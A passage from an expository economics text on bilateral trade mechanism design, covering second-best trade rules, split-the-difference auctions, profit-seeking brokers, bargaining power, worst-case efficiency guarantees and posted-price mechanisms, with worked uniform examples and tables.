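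### The regular case and ironing

The monotonicity condition holds if φ_B and φ_S are both increasing, which economists call the regular case. *Incomplete-Information Models for Industrial Organization* (Loertscher and Marx, 2021) explains this assumption by comparing the virtual value with a monopolist's marginal revenue. To sell to one more buyer, a monopolist must lower the price for everyone who would have bought anyway. The extra revenue from reaching buyers with value b is φ_B(b), so a regular distribution is one where each further sale adds less revenue than the last.

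Regularity can fail when many values lie close together. Suppose nine buyers in ten have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The virtual value rises to 0.44 just below 0.5, then drops to 0 just above it. Slightly smoothing the abrupt change in density at 0.5 would not remove this drop. Under the formula, the mediator could then trade with a buyer whose value is 0.49 but refuse one whose value is 0.51, so the second buyer would claim 0.49.

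Ironing, a technique Myerson developed for auctions, fixes this. It replaces the partly adjusted virtual value with a constant over a range of buyer values around the drop, so that all buyers in that range are equally likely to trade. The rest of the solution has the same form as before.

### Which trades to give up

In the uniform example, the partly adjusted virtual value is (1 + α)b − α and the partly adjusted virtual cost is (1 + α)s. Trade therefore occurs when

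b − s > α/(1 + α),

so the best rule requires a minimum gap between the two values, and this gap is the same for every pair. Call it g.

The budget balances when the average gap among the pairs who trade is 1/2. If trade requires a gap of at least g, the average is g + (1 − g)/3, and setting this equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4. The weight α is then 1/3 and λ is 1/2.

Trade occurs when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which happens with probability 9/32. The average gain in these trades is 1/2, so the expected gains are 9/64. This is 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the first-best gains of 1/6.

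Although 7/16 of the efficient trades fail, they account for only 5/32 of the first-best gains, because their average gain is small, about 0.12.

Cancelling these trades also loses the least in gains per unit of budget improvement. Cancelling a trade with gap d loses d in gains and improves the budget by 1 − 2d, a ratio of d/(1 − 2d).

| Gap between the values | Gain given up | Budget improvement | Gain given up per unit of budget |
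|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

The designer rules out the trades with the smallest gaps first and stops when the deficit is gone. This happens at a gap of 1/4, where the gains lost per unit of deficit removed equal 1/2, the value of λ. A posted price of 1/2 also balances the budget, but it achieves smaller gains because it allows some trades with tiny gaps and prevents others with much larger gaps.

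In the same example, the first units of an outside subsidy would raise the gains from trade by half the amount spent, since they restore trades with gaps just below 1/4. The return then falls towards zero as the remaining gaps shrink. Full efficiency requires a subsidy of 1/6 and adds only 5/192 to the gains, or about 16 cents per dollar of subsidy. The traders keep the subsidy, so it isn't wasted. But if raising taxes harms the economy at all, a government should stop short of full efficiency, because the last few trades add almost nothing to the gains.

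### Splitting the difference

To apply this rule directly, a mediator would have to know both distributions and calculate α. In the uniform example, a much simpler procedure gives the same result. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, the seller keeps the good.

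Neither trader is honest in this auction. In one equilibrium,

- a seller with value s asks 2s/3 + 1/4;
- a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12.

To check the seller's rule, suppose buyers follow theirs, so that their offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. A sale happens whenever the offer lies between the ask a and 3/4. If the seller raises a slightly, the price of each remaining sale rises by half the increase, but the seller loses the sales in which the offer was just above a, each worth about a − s. The two effects cancel when (3/4 − a)/2 = a − s, which gives a = 2s/3 + 1/4. The buyer's rule follows in the same way.

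The offer is at least the ask exactly when b − s is at least 1/4, so this equilibrium reaches the second best. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the seller asks 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If the values are 0.5 and 0.7, the seller asks about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2.

Nobody ever trades at a loss here, although the second best requires only that traders not expect to lose. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, cite Thomas Gresik's more general result that replacing interim with ex post individual rationality does not change which trade rules are second best.

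They also report a serious objection to such rules. With probability 7/32, the sealed prices reveal that a trade would benefit both sides, but the rules forbid it. The traders then have good reason to reopen the negotiation, and if they expect to do so, they will choose different prices in the first place. The second best therefore relies on a commitment to walk away from known gains. Loertscher and Marx see the approach's ability to give traders this commitment as a merit, because being able to walk away is a large part of what people mean by bargaining power. This defence is reasonable when a large company buys from small suppliers, but less so when two individuals haggle over a piano.

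### The other equilibria

The split-the-difference auction has many other equilibria, some of them very inefficient. Take any price p between 0 and 1. Suppose sellers with values below p ask exactly p and all other sellers ask 1, while buyers with values above p offer exactly p and all other buyers offer 0. A seller who asks for more than p loses every sale, and one who asks for less only lowers the price. Likewise, a buyer who offers less than p loses every purchase, and one who offers more only raises the price. Nobody therefore gains by changing their behaviour alone.

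The auction then works like a posted price of p, with expected gains of p(1 − p)/2. If the traders settle on p = 0.5, they realize 75 percent of the first-best gains, compared with 27 percent at p = 0.9. The gains approach zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found two infinite families of equilibria in the uniform case. In one, prices vary smoothly with values, and in the other they move in steps, as in the example above. The outcomes range from the second best to worthless. The step equilibria all survive trembling-hand perfection, a standard test of whether an equilibrium is robust to small mistakes by the traders. Leininger and colleagues called this "a strong indictment of the theory of equilibrium with incomplete information". The later *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining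 with incomplete information* (1989) is slightly more hopeful, since the auction could still be useful if people keep to linear strategies. Subjects in the experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* used roughly linear strategies.

In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved that for almost all beliefs in the class they studied, every equilibrium of this kind of auction falls short of what the best mechanism could achieve. The good equilibrium under the uniform distribution is therefore an exception, and this convenient example makes splitting the difference look better than it generally is.

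An intermediary can avoid both problems by charging fees. *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Applications to Mergers, Investment, and Vertical Integration* (Loertscher and Marx, 2022) models bargaining as a mechanism that maximizes the firms' weighted welfare, and shows in its online appendix that a fee-setting intermediary can reach the optimum for general regular distributions.

In the uniform example, their construction amounts to letting the buyer make a single offer p, which the seller accepts or rejects. If the seller accepts, the buyer also pays the intermediary a fee of 1/4 − p/2, which becomes a subsidy when p is above 1/2. Without the fee, a buyer with value b would offer b/2. With the fee, the buyer's expected gain is p(b − p/2 − 1/4), so the best offer is b − 1/4, and trade occurs exactly when b − s is at least 1/4. The fees and subsidies cancel on average. The seller only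 has to decide whether p exceeds s, so mistaken expectations about each other cannot lead the traders to a bad equilibrium.

### A broker who wants a profit

Suppose all trade goes through a broker who keeps any surplus. The broker's expected profit is the left side of the budget inequality minus whatever the worst-off types gain. A profit-seeking broker therefore leaves those types no gain and allows only trades whose virtual value exceeds their virtual cost. This is the rule with α = 1. In the uniform example it requires 2b − 1 > 2s, so b must exceed s by more than 1/2.

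Myerson and Satterthwaite give payments that achieve this. When trade occurs, the buyer pays s + 1/2, the lowest value at which the buyer would have got the good, and the seller receives b − 1/2, the highest value at which the seller would have sold. Each price depends only on the other trader's report, so honest reporting is optimal for the same reason as in a second-price auction. If the seller's value is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.9, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.4 and the broker keeps 0.2.

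The broker earns 1/24 on average. A broker who always charged the buyer 2/3 and paid the seller 1/3 would earn 1/27, so most of the profit comes from the spread between the prices, and adjusting them to the reports adds little.

| Rule | Minimum gap | Probability of trade | Expected gains | Share of first best | Expected budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% | −1/6 |
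| Second best | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% | 0 |
| Profit-seeking broker | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% | 1/24 |

The broker destroys half of the first-best gains and keeps half of what is left.

### Unequal bargaining power

The second best counts a dollar for the buyer the same as a dollar for the seller. In the model of Loertscher and Marx, bargaining power is the weight that the mechanism gives each trader's expected gain. If these weights are w_B and w_S, trade occurs when

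b − (1 − w_B/ρ)(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) ≥ s + (1 − w_S/ρ)F_S(s)/f_S(s),

where ρ is the value of a unit of budget and is at least as large as either weight. The derivation is the same as before, except that money left with a trader now counts at that trader's weight. The mechanism has less reason to withhold rent from a powerful trader, so it adjusts that trader's value less. When both weights are 1, we are back at the second best.

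In the uniform example, giving all the weight to the seller sets ρ = 1. The buyer's value gets the full adjustment and the seller's gets none, so trade occurs when 2b − 1 ≥ s. The same trades occur when the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of (1 + s)/2. The seller then expects a gain of 1/12 and the buyer 1/24, for a total of 1/8. With equal weights, each expects 9/128, for a total of 9/64, which is 12.5% higher.

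Steven Williams studied such efficient rules in *Efficient performance in two agent bargaining* (1987). Loertscher and Marx credit him with showing that, in the uniform case, the sealed-price auction can reach the optimum for any weights if it divides the difference unequally. Let the price be k times the buyer's offer plus 1 − k times the seller's ask. Trade in the linear equilibrium then requires

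b ≥ s(1 + k)/(2 − k) + (1 − k)/2.

A higher k gives the buyer more power, although it seems to favour the seller because it moves the price towards the buyer's offer. When k = 1, the buyer's offer is the price, as in the first section's example of an honest seller and a buyer who reports half their value.

In models where the traders know each other's values, such as John Nash's bargaining solution, bargaining power determines only how they divide a fixed gain. When values are private, it also affects the size of the gain, which matters for competition policy. Loertscher and Marx find that a merger between competitors can raise total surplus by shifting bargaining power, for example from a dominant buyer to weak suppliers. They find no basis for presuming that a merger between a supplier and its customer raises total surplus.

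Unequal bargaining power can prevent trades even when the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out efficient trade. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, show that when the two ranges of values don't overlap but lie close together, bargaining is efficient only if the bargaining weights are similar enough. Suppose the seller's value, s, is uniform on [0,1] and the buyer's is uniform on [1,2]. At a fixed price of 1, they would always trade. But a seller with all the bargaining power asks 1 + s/2, and a quarter of the trades fail. If the buyer's value is instead uniform on [2,3], the same seller asks 2, and every buyer accepts.

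## How much can be lost in the worst case

In the uniform example, the second best achieves 84 percent of the first-best gains. The share varies with the distributions, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies only that it is below 100 percent. For almost forty years, nobody knew whether it could be arbitrarily close to zero.

At least half of the expected first-best gains from trade remain for any independent distributions of the two values, provided those gains are finite. For some distributions, the share is arbitrarily close to one half.

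### From one eighth to one half

In *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021) proved the first positive guarantee, a share of 1/8.23, or about 12 percent. The second-best mechanism depends on the distributions in complicated ways, so they studied a simpler procedure in which one trader, who can be chosen by a coin toss, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Any guarantee for this procedure also holds for the second best, which does at least as well.

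*Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* (Fei 2022) raised the guarantee to 1/3.15, or about 32 percent, of the first-best gains. Fei also credits Leininger, Linhart and Radner, and later Blumrosen and Mizrahi, with distributions for which the second best achieves only 2/e, or about 74 percent. The worst case therefore lay between 32 and 74 percent.

Liu and colleagues settled the question in June 2026. Their proof constructs a trade rule by going through the buyer's possible values from lowest to highest. At each value, it raises the probability of trade with the lowest-cost sellers until an inequality for that value holds. Trades at low values increase the rents of all buyers with higher values, which makes later steps harder, so the construction might run out of suitable sellers. Liu and colleagues rule this out by showing that any shortest failing case would contain an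 even shorter one.

This argument is long. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, found a much shorter one.

### The short proof

The proof uses λ, the price of budget money from the previous section, and α = λ/(1 + λ). Write β(b) for the buyer's partly adjusted virtual value and γ(s) for the seller's partly adjusted virtual cost:

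β(b) = b − α(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) and γ(s) = s + αF_S(s)/f_S(s).

Bergemann and colleagues work with finitely many values and need no regularity assumption, but the steps are easiest to follow with a continuum of values in the regular case.

**Duality.** For a given λ, the designer's combined objective is largest when trade occurs exactly if β(b) exceeds γ(s). Its value is then

D(λ) = (1 + λ)·E[max(β(b) − γ(s), 0)].

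By the argument of the previous section, the second best is at most D(λ) for every λ, with equality for some λ. So it is enough to prove that D(λ) is at least half of the first best for every λ.

**Recovering the true values.** The first best is E[max(b − s, 0)], which involves true values instead of adjusted ones. To get from one to the other, let the buyer's value drift upwards from b at the speed α(1 − F_B)/f_B, which is the amount that β subtracts. If V(θ) is the value after time θ, then β(V) = V − V′. Now stop the drift at a random time that is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The average of β at the stopping point is

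∫ e^(−θ)(V − V′) dθ = V(0) = b,

because the integrand is the derivative of −e^(−θ)V. The true value is therefore the average of the adjusted values at which the drift might stop.

In the uniform example, λ is 1/2 and α is 1/3. For a buyer with value 0.4, β starts at 0.2 and rises towards 1 as the value drifts upwards. The average of β at the stopping time is 0.4. The seller's value drifts downwards in the same way. With finitely many values, a Markov chain replaces the drift and jumps at random from each type to types that might be tempted to imitate it.

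**Jensen's inequality.** Let b̂ and ŝ be the stopping points. For given b and s, the gap β(b̂) − γ(ŝ) averages b − s. Replacing negative gaps with zero can only raise the average, so max(b − s, 0) is at most the average of max(β(b̂) − γ(ŝ), 0). Averaging over b and s as well gives

first best ≤ E[max(β(b̂) − γ(ŝ), 0)].

**The density bound.** The right side resembles D(λ)/(1 + λ), except that it averages over stopping points instead of original values. The drift makes high buyer values more common, but only to a limited extent. In time θ_B, it multiplies the probability that another buyer would have a higher value by e^(−αθ_B). No value therefore becomes more than e^(αθ_B) times as likely as before. The same holds for the seller with time θ_S, so

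first best ≤ E[e^(α(θ_B + θ_S))] · D(λ)/(1 + λ).

To finish the proof, we need this expectation to be at most 2(1 + λ).

If the two stopping times are independent, the expectation is the product of two equal factors, each 1/(1 − α) = 1 + λ. This shows only that D(λ) is at least 1/(1 + λ) of the first best, which is less than half once λ exceeds 1. The expectation is so large because both stopping times are sometimes large together.

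But the earlier steps don't require the clocks to be independent, because the average of β(b̂) − γ(ŝ) depends only on each clock's own distribution. Bergemann and colleagues therefore draw one number u uniformly from [0,1] and set θ_B = −ln u and θ_S = −ln(1 − u). Each time is still exponential with mean 1, but a long time for one trader now always comes with a short time for the other.

**The beta integral.** The expectation is now

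∫ u^(−α)(1 − u)^(−α) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Multiplying the integrand by u + (1 − u), which equals 1, shows that it is less than u^(−α) + (1 − u)^(−α). Each term integrates to 1 + λ, so the expectation is less than 2(1 + λ), as required.

The next table gives the lower bound on D(λ), as a share of the first best, under each choice of clocks.

| λ | Independent clocks | Paired clocks |
|---|---|---|
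| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% |
| 9 | 10% | 51% |

Bei and colleagues reach the same figures by a different method and show that those in the last column cannot be improved for any λ. The second best can still do better for particular distributions. In the uniform example, where λ is 1/2, it achieves 84 percent rather than 73 percent.

### Distributions that lose almost half

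An example shows how the losses arise. Suppose the good is worth 1 to the buyer with probability 1 percent and 0.0025 otherwise, and worth 0 to the seller with probability 1 percent and 0.9975 otherwise. If both traders have their rare value, trade creates a gain of 1 and adds 1 to the budget. If only one does, trade creates a gain of 0.0025. These small trades reduce the budget because they give traders with rare values a reason to pretend to have common ones.

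The surplus from the large trade pays for two thirds of the small ones, so the second best achieves 89 percent of the first best. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proves that this share is never below 8/9 when each trader has only two possible values. The share in the example approaches 8/9 as the 1 percent and the 0.0025 shrink in proportion.

To lose more, the small trades must matter more in total. The tight family in the June proof achieves this with a continuum of values. For a chosen λ and a small number c, the buyer's value is at least b with probability

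(αc/(αc + b))^α, for b between 0 and 1.

The seller's distribution is the mirror image of the buyer's, so 1 − s has the same distribution as b. Most buyers have values near 0 and most sellers have values near 1, but b = 1 and s = 0 each occur with the same small probability.

The following table shows the limit as c approaches zero when λ is 9. All gains are in units of the expected gains from trades between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1.

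| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Budget effect per unit of gain | First-best gains | Second-best gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Below 1 | −1/9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Above 0 | 1 | −1/9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Above 0 | Below 1 | −11/9 or worse | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **19.7** | **10** |

Only the trade between the two extreme types adds to the budget. Its surplus of 1 can pay for further gains of 9, but the trades that involve exactly one extreme type would yield 18. The optimum therefore forgoes half of those gains, along with every trade between two non-extreme types. The resulting share is 51 percent, as in the last row of the clock table, and it approaches one half as λ grows.

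Under the optimal mechanism, a seller with value 0 trades if the buyer's value is at least some cutoff y, and a buyer with value 1 trades if the seller's value is at most 1 − y. When λ is 9, y is about 0.001. Each trade this excludes would produce only a tiny gain, but low buyer values and high seller values are so common that the excluded trades account for half of the possible gains involving a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 1.

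Liu and colleagues obtain a share of 1/2 by taking c to zero first and 1 by taking λ to infinity first. A trade between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value b < 1 costs the budget c + b/λ. If c shrinks while λ stays fixed, this cost becomes proportional to the gain, and the surplus runs out halfway. If λ grows while c stays fixed, every such trade costs about c, however large its gain. The optimum then balances the budget by dropping only trades with gains below about c, and its share approaches 100 percent as c shrinks.

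Their formulas also show how extreme the bad cases are. With λ = 9 and c equal to one millionth, the second best achieves about 68 percent. The share falls to 51 percent only when c is around 10^(−20), and the buyer then has value 1 with a probability of about one in a billion billion. One half is the right guarantee for someone who knows nothing about the distributions, but a poor forecast for an actual sale.

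### What a subsidy adds

Bei and colleagues also find the exact worst case when an outsider covers part of the deficit. If the subsidy is a fraction δ of the first-best gains, the guaranteed share is the smallest value, over all λ, of the paired-clock figure for λ plus λδ.

| Subsidy, as a share of first-best gains | Guaranteed share of first-best gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 73% |
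| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

A small subsidy helps a lot because the worst distributions are those for which budget money is most valuable. At λ = 9, a subsidy of 1 percent raises the bound by nine percentage points. Guaranteeing full efficiency for every distribution takes a subsidy as large as the first-best gains, and even the uniform example needs that much.

### The random-offer mechanism

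In the random-offer mechanism, a fair coin decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform example, the expected gains are 1/8 whichever side makes the offer, so the mechanism achieves 3/4 of the first-best gains. Hartline and Wang (*A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, 2025) point out that the organiser can run it without knowing either distribution, although the traders still need this knowledge to choose good offers.

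If the same side always makes the offer, no fixed share of the first-best gains is guaranteed. Suppose the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 to 1,000. Every price in this range earns the seller 1 on average, and a tiny change to the distribution would make 1,000 the best choice. The expected gains from trade would then be about 1, compared with a first best of about 7.9. When the buyer makes the offer, the buyer offers 0 and always gets the good. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer therefore secures more than half of the first best here.

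Hartline and Wang give a short proof that the mechanism always achieves at least a quarter of the first-best gain. For a fixed buyer's value b, the expected first-best gain is the integral of F_S(p) over all prices p below b. Let m be the price that sellers accept half as often as they accept b, so F_S(m) = F_S(b)/2.

- Prices between m and b contribute at most (b − m)F_S(b) to this integral. A buyer who offers m earns half of that, (b − m)F_S(m).
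- For prices below m, suppose a seller with value s asks the price t at which F_S(t) = 2F_S(s). Any price p below m then lies between s and t for half of the sellers with values below p. In these cases t is below b, so the buyer accepts. The seller therefore earns at least half of what these prices contribute.

The traders earn at least as much from their best offers as from these simple ones. Each trader makes the offer only half the time, so together they earn at least a quarter of the first best.

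Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, raised the guarantee to 1/π, or 31.8 percent, by setting λ to 1. The designer's combined objective for a trade then splits into two parts:

(b − s) + (φ_B(b) − φ_S(s)) = (φ_B(b) − s) + (b − φ_S(s)).

The seller's best offer maximizes the average of the first part, and the buyer's best offer maximizes the average of the second. Their expected profits from these offers therefore add up to at least D(1), which is at least 2/π of the first best. Since a coin toss decides which of them makes the offer, the guarantee is half of this, or 1/π of the first best. The same argument shows that random offers achieve at least half of the second best, which Johannes Brustle and colleagues had already proved in 2017.

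In *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) give the best guarantee so far, 1/e (about 36.8 percent) of the first-best gains. They rank buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest value up, then multiply the buyer's rank by e^(−h) and the seller's by e^(−(1 − h)), where h is uniform on [0,1]. Price offers based on these smaller ranks earn an expected profit of exactly 1/e of the first-best gains, and the traders' best offers earn at least as much.

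Random offers secure half of the second best, but Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2021) refuted the natural conjecture that they also secure half of the first best. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* gives distributions for which the share is below 0.495. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, used an AI-guided search to reach 0.482, and Jo later found distributions with a share of about 0.460.

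*An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) gives the hardest known cases, with a share of about 0.437. The buyer's distribution leads every seller to ask the highest possible price. The seller's distribution starts with a probability mass at the lowest value, which leads buyers to make very low offers. Shang and Chen replace this mass with a shrunken copy of the whole distribution and repeat the step many times, so that losses build up at ever smaller scales. The exact guarantee for random offers in bilateral trade is still unknown, but it lies between 0.368 and 0.437.

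### Narrower assumptions and larger markets

The guarantee for the second best improves if we know something about the distributions. A common assumption is a monotone hazard rate, which means that f_B(b)/(1 − F_B(b)) never falls as b rises. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it. The tight family does not, because its hazard rate, α/(αc + b), falls as b rises. Liu, Qin and Wang show that if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the worst-case share is about 72.5 percent for any seller's distribution, as long as both distributions are bounded. Under the same assumption, Fei shows that letting the seller make every offer guarantees a share of exactly 1/(e − 1), or about 58 percent.

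The worst-case share is also higher when the traders have few possible values. If the buyer has two, the share is 8/9 when the seller also has two and 27/32 when the seller has three, and it falls towards 4/5 as the number of seller values grows. Typical cases can do better. In Myerson's example with two possible values on each side, the best plan keeps about 95 percent of the first-best gains.

Competition between traders does not lower these guarantees. In a matching market, each buyer wants one unit, each seller has one, and the rules may restrict which trades can happen together, but any subset of an allowed set of trades must also be allowed. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, by Bei and colleagues, proves that the second best still achieves at least half of the first best. Liu, Qin and Wang show more generally how to extend guarantees from two traders to matching markets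 without loss, and their figures of 0.725 and 8/9 hold there too.

The generalized random-offer mechanism guarantees exactly 1/e in matching markets. Bei, Wu and Zhou construct markets in which many uncertain trades compete with one certain trade for limited capacity. The uncertain trades are almost always worth more in total, but the mechanism almost always selects the certain one, whichever side makes the offers.

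Bergemann and colleagues extend the guarantee of one half to traders who deal in several goods. A trader's values for different goods add up and may be correlated, but different traders' values must be independent. The proof does not need a description of the second-best mechanism in such markets, and nobody has a useful general one. All buyers share one clock and all sellers share the other. Each trade involves only one buyer and one seller, so the loss is only one factor per side, however many traders there are. Applying the density bound to every trader separately would multiply the loss with each additional trader.

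## Honesty whatever the other side does

The second-best and random-offer mechanisms only work as intended if the traders know enough about each other's distributions. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, warn that Bayesian mechanisms may guarantee nothing if even one trader is slightly wrong about a distribution. A designer who worries about this can impose stricter conditions, each of which must hold for every pair of values:

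- honesty is a dominant strategy;
- neither trader loses by taking part;
- the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives.

A posted price meets all these conditions, whether it is fixed or drawn at random. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) proved in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that essentially no other mechanism does.

### Why only posted prices remain

Suppose first that the mechanism uses no randomness. If there is no trade, no money can change hands, because any payment to one trader would be a loss to the other. If there is trade, the price cannot depend on either trader's report, because a trader who could change the price would send whichever report got them the best one.

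All trades must therefore happen at the same price. Given any two pairs of values that trade, we can start from either pair and lower the seller's value to the lower of the two, then raise the buyer's value to the higher. Trade still happens after each step, because lowering the seller's value or raising the buyer's never prevents a trade, and the price stays the same. Both starting pairs lead to the same final pair, so both trade at its price, p. Any seller with a value below p and any buyer with a value above p would gain from trading at p, and could do so by imitating types that trade. Honesty is optimal only if the mechanism lets them trade when they report truthfully, so the mechanism must be a posted price.

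With randomness, let x(s,b) be the probability of trade and p(s,b) the average payment, and suppose both are smooth. For honesty to be optimal for the buyer, the payment must change with b at the rate b·∂x/∂b. For the seller, it must change with s at the rate s·∂x/∂s. Differentiating the buyer's condition with respect to s and the seller's with respect to b gives the same quantity, ∂²p/∂s∂b, so

b·∂²x/∂s∂b = s·∂²x/∂s∂b.

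When b exceeds s, this is possible only if the cross derivative is zero. The probability of trade is then a function of b plus a function of s. It must also shrink to zero as b approaches s. If it approached some positive number A instead, each trader's rent would be about A(b − s), and together they would need twice what the trade creates. It follows that

x(s,b) = G(b) − G(s)

for some increasing function G. This is the probability that a random price with distribution G falls between s and b.

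Some mechanisms of this kind don't look like posted prices. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) gives an example in which the traders trade with probability b − s, at a price halfway between their reports. A seller who exaggerates raises the price but lowers the chance of a sale, and the two effects cancel exactly at the honest report. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, they trade half the time at 0.55. A posted price drawn uniformly from [0,1] gives each trader the same expected gain as this mechanism does, since it falls between 0.3 and 0.8 half the time and then averages 0.55.

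According to Čopič and Ponsatí, Hagerty and Rogerson proved their result for mechanisms that are smooth, deterministic or made up of steps. Čopič and Ponsatí removed these restrictions by approximating an arbitrary mechanism with step functions. If the possible values are discrete, the result needs an extra condition, which *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* calls allocation maximality.

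Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extend the result to deterministic mechanisms for several goods, where posted prices are less useful. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, consider a seller with M units of a good and a price per unit that an outsider sets. They show that without further restrictions on the traders' values, no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee more than 1/M of the gains available at that price.

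With a single good, the designer only has to choose a price. The expected gains from a lottery over prices are a weighted average of the expected gains at each price, so a lottery never beats the best price in it. In the uniform example, the best price is 1/2, which yields expected gains of 1/8, three quarters of the first best. A uniformly random price yields only 1/12.

### Why the Bayesian equivalence does not help

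The second best yields 9/64 in the uniform example, 1/64 more than the best posted price. This seems to contradict the result of Gershkov and colleagues that every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same expected utilities and surplus.

Gershkov and colleagues change the trade rule while keeping each type's average probability of trade. Suppose each trader is equally likely to be keen or reluctant, and the good changes hands with probability 1/2 if both are keen or both are reluctant, and 1/4 otherwise. Honesty cannot be a dominant strategy under this rule, because when the seller is reluctant, a keen buyer trades less often than a reluctant one. But every type trades with probability 3/8 on average, so the designer can use 3/8 for every pair instead. Expected gains don't change, because utilities are linear in values. In general, Gershkov and colleagues choose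 the rule whose squared probabilities have the smallest average among all rules that keep these averages, and prove that under it a keener trader always trades at least as often as a less keen one.

Voluntary participation still holds after the change, in a stricter form. If every type was willing to take part in the Bayesian mechanism, no trader ever loses in its counterpart. The budget, however, may balance only on average, because the construction preserves only the average payments.

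In the uniform example, the second-best rule allows trade when b − s is at least 1/4. Keener traders already trade more often under this rule, so only the payments need to change. On the same principle as the profit-seeking broker's prices, the buyer pays s + 1/4 and the seller receives b − 1/4. Honesty is then a dominant strategy and nobody ever loses. The mediator's budget balances on average, but not for each pair:

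| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Mediator's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The conversion from the first section would balance the budget for every pair, but it would violate the other two conditions. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer would pay about 0.27, so the seller would lose money. A buyer who knew the seller's value could also claim a value of 0.65 and pay only 0.24. The extra 1/64 is therefore available with dominant strategies only if a mediator can absorb losses on individual trades.

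### What a fixed price guarantees in gains

McAfee gives a simple lower bound on the gains from trade at a posted price p. The first-best gains are the integral of F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) over all prices t. The gains at the posted price are the integral over t of the probability that both traders accept p and t lies between their values.

- If t is above p, this probability is F_S(p)(1 − F_B(t)), which is at least F_S(p) times the first-best term.
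- If t is below p, it is F_S(t)(1 − F_B(p)), which is at least 1 − F_B(p) times the first-best term.

The fraction of the first-best gains achieved at price p is therefore at least the smaller of F_S(p), the probability that the seller accepts, and 1 − F_B(p), the probability that the buyer accepts. If the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's, any price between the two medians makes both probabilities at least 1/2, which guarantees at least half of the first-best gains.

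The actual share of the possible gains from trade is often higher. For example, when the buyer's and seller's values have the same exponential distribution, a price equal to the distribution's mean achieves 2/e of those gains, or about 74 percent.

If the seller usually values the good more, there is no general guarantee. Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2018), in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give an example with values between 0 and some large number t. The buyer's density falls exponentially from 0 and the seller's rises exponentially towards t, so most buyers have values near 0 and most sellers near t. At every price well inside the range, the probability that both traders accept is about e^(−t). Adding up this probability over the whole range gives first-best gains of about (t − 2)e^(−t). At a single price, trade happens only if the seller's value is below the price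 and the buyer's is above it. The average gain from these trades is about 2, so the price secures about 2e^(−t). With t = 22, no price secures more than about a tenth of the first-best gains, and the share falls towards zero as t grows.

Liu and colleagues proved that the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains from trade for all distributions, including these. Requiring dominant strategies and exact budget balance can therefore eliminate almost all the gains that Bayesian bargaining could achieve.

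### Why welfare is an easier target

Many computer scientists instead measure a mechanism by total welfare, which is the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. Welfare equals the seller's value plus any gains from trade, so even a mechanism that never trades produces some welfare. In the uniform example, never trading gives average welfare of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the first-best.

| Mechanism | Share of first-best gains | Share of first-best welfare |
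|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0% | 75% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 75% | 94% |
| Second best | 84% | 96% |

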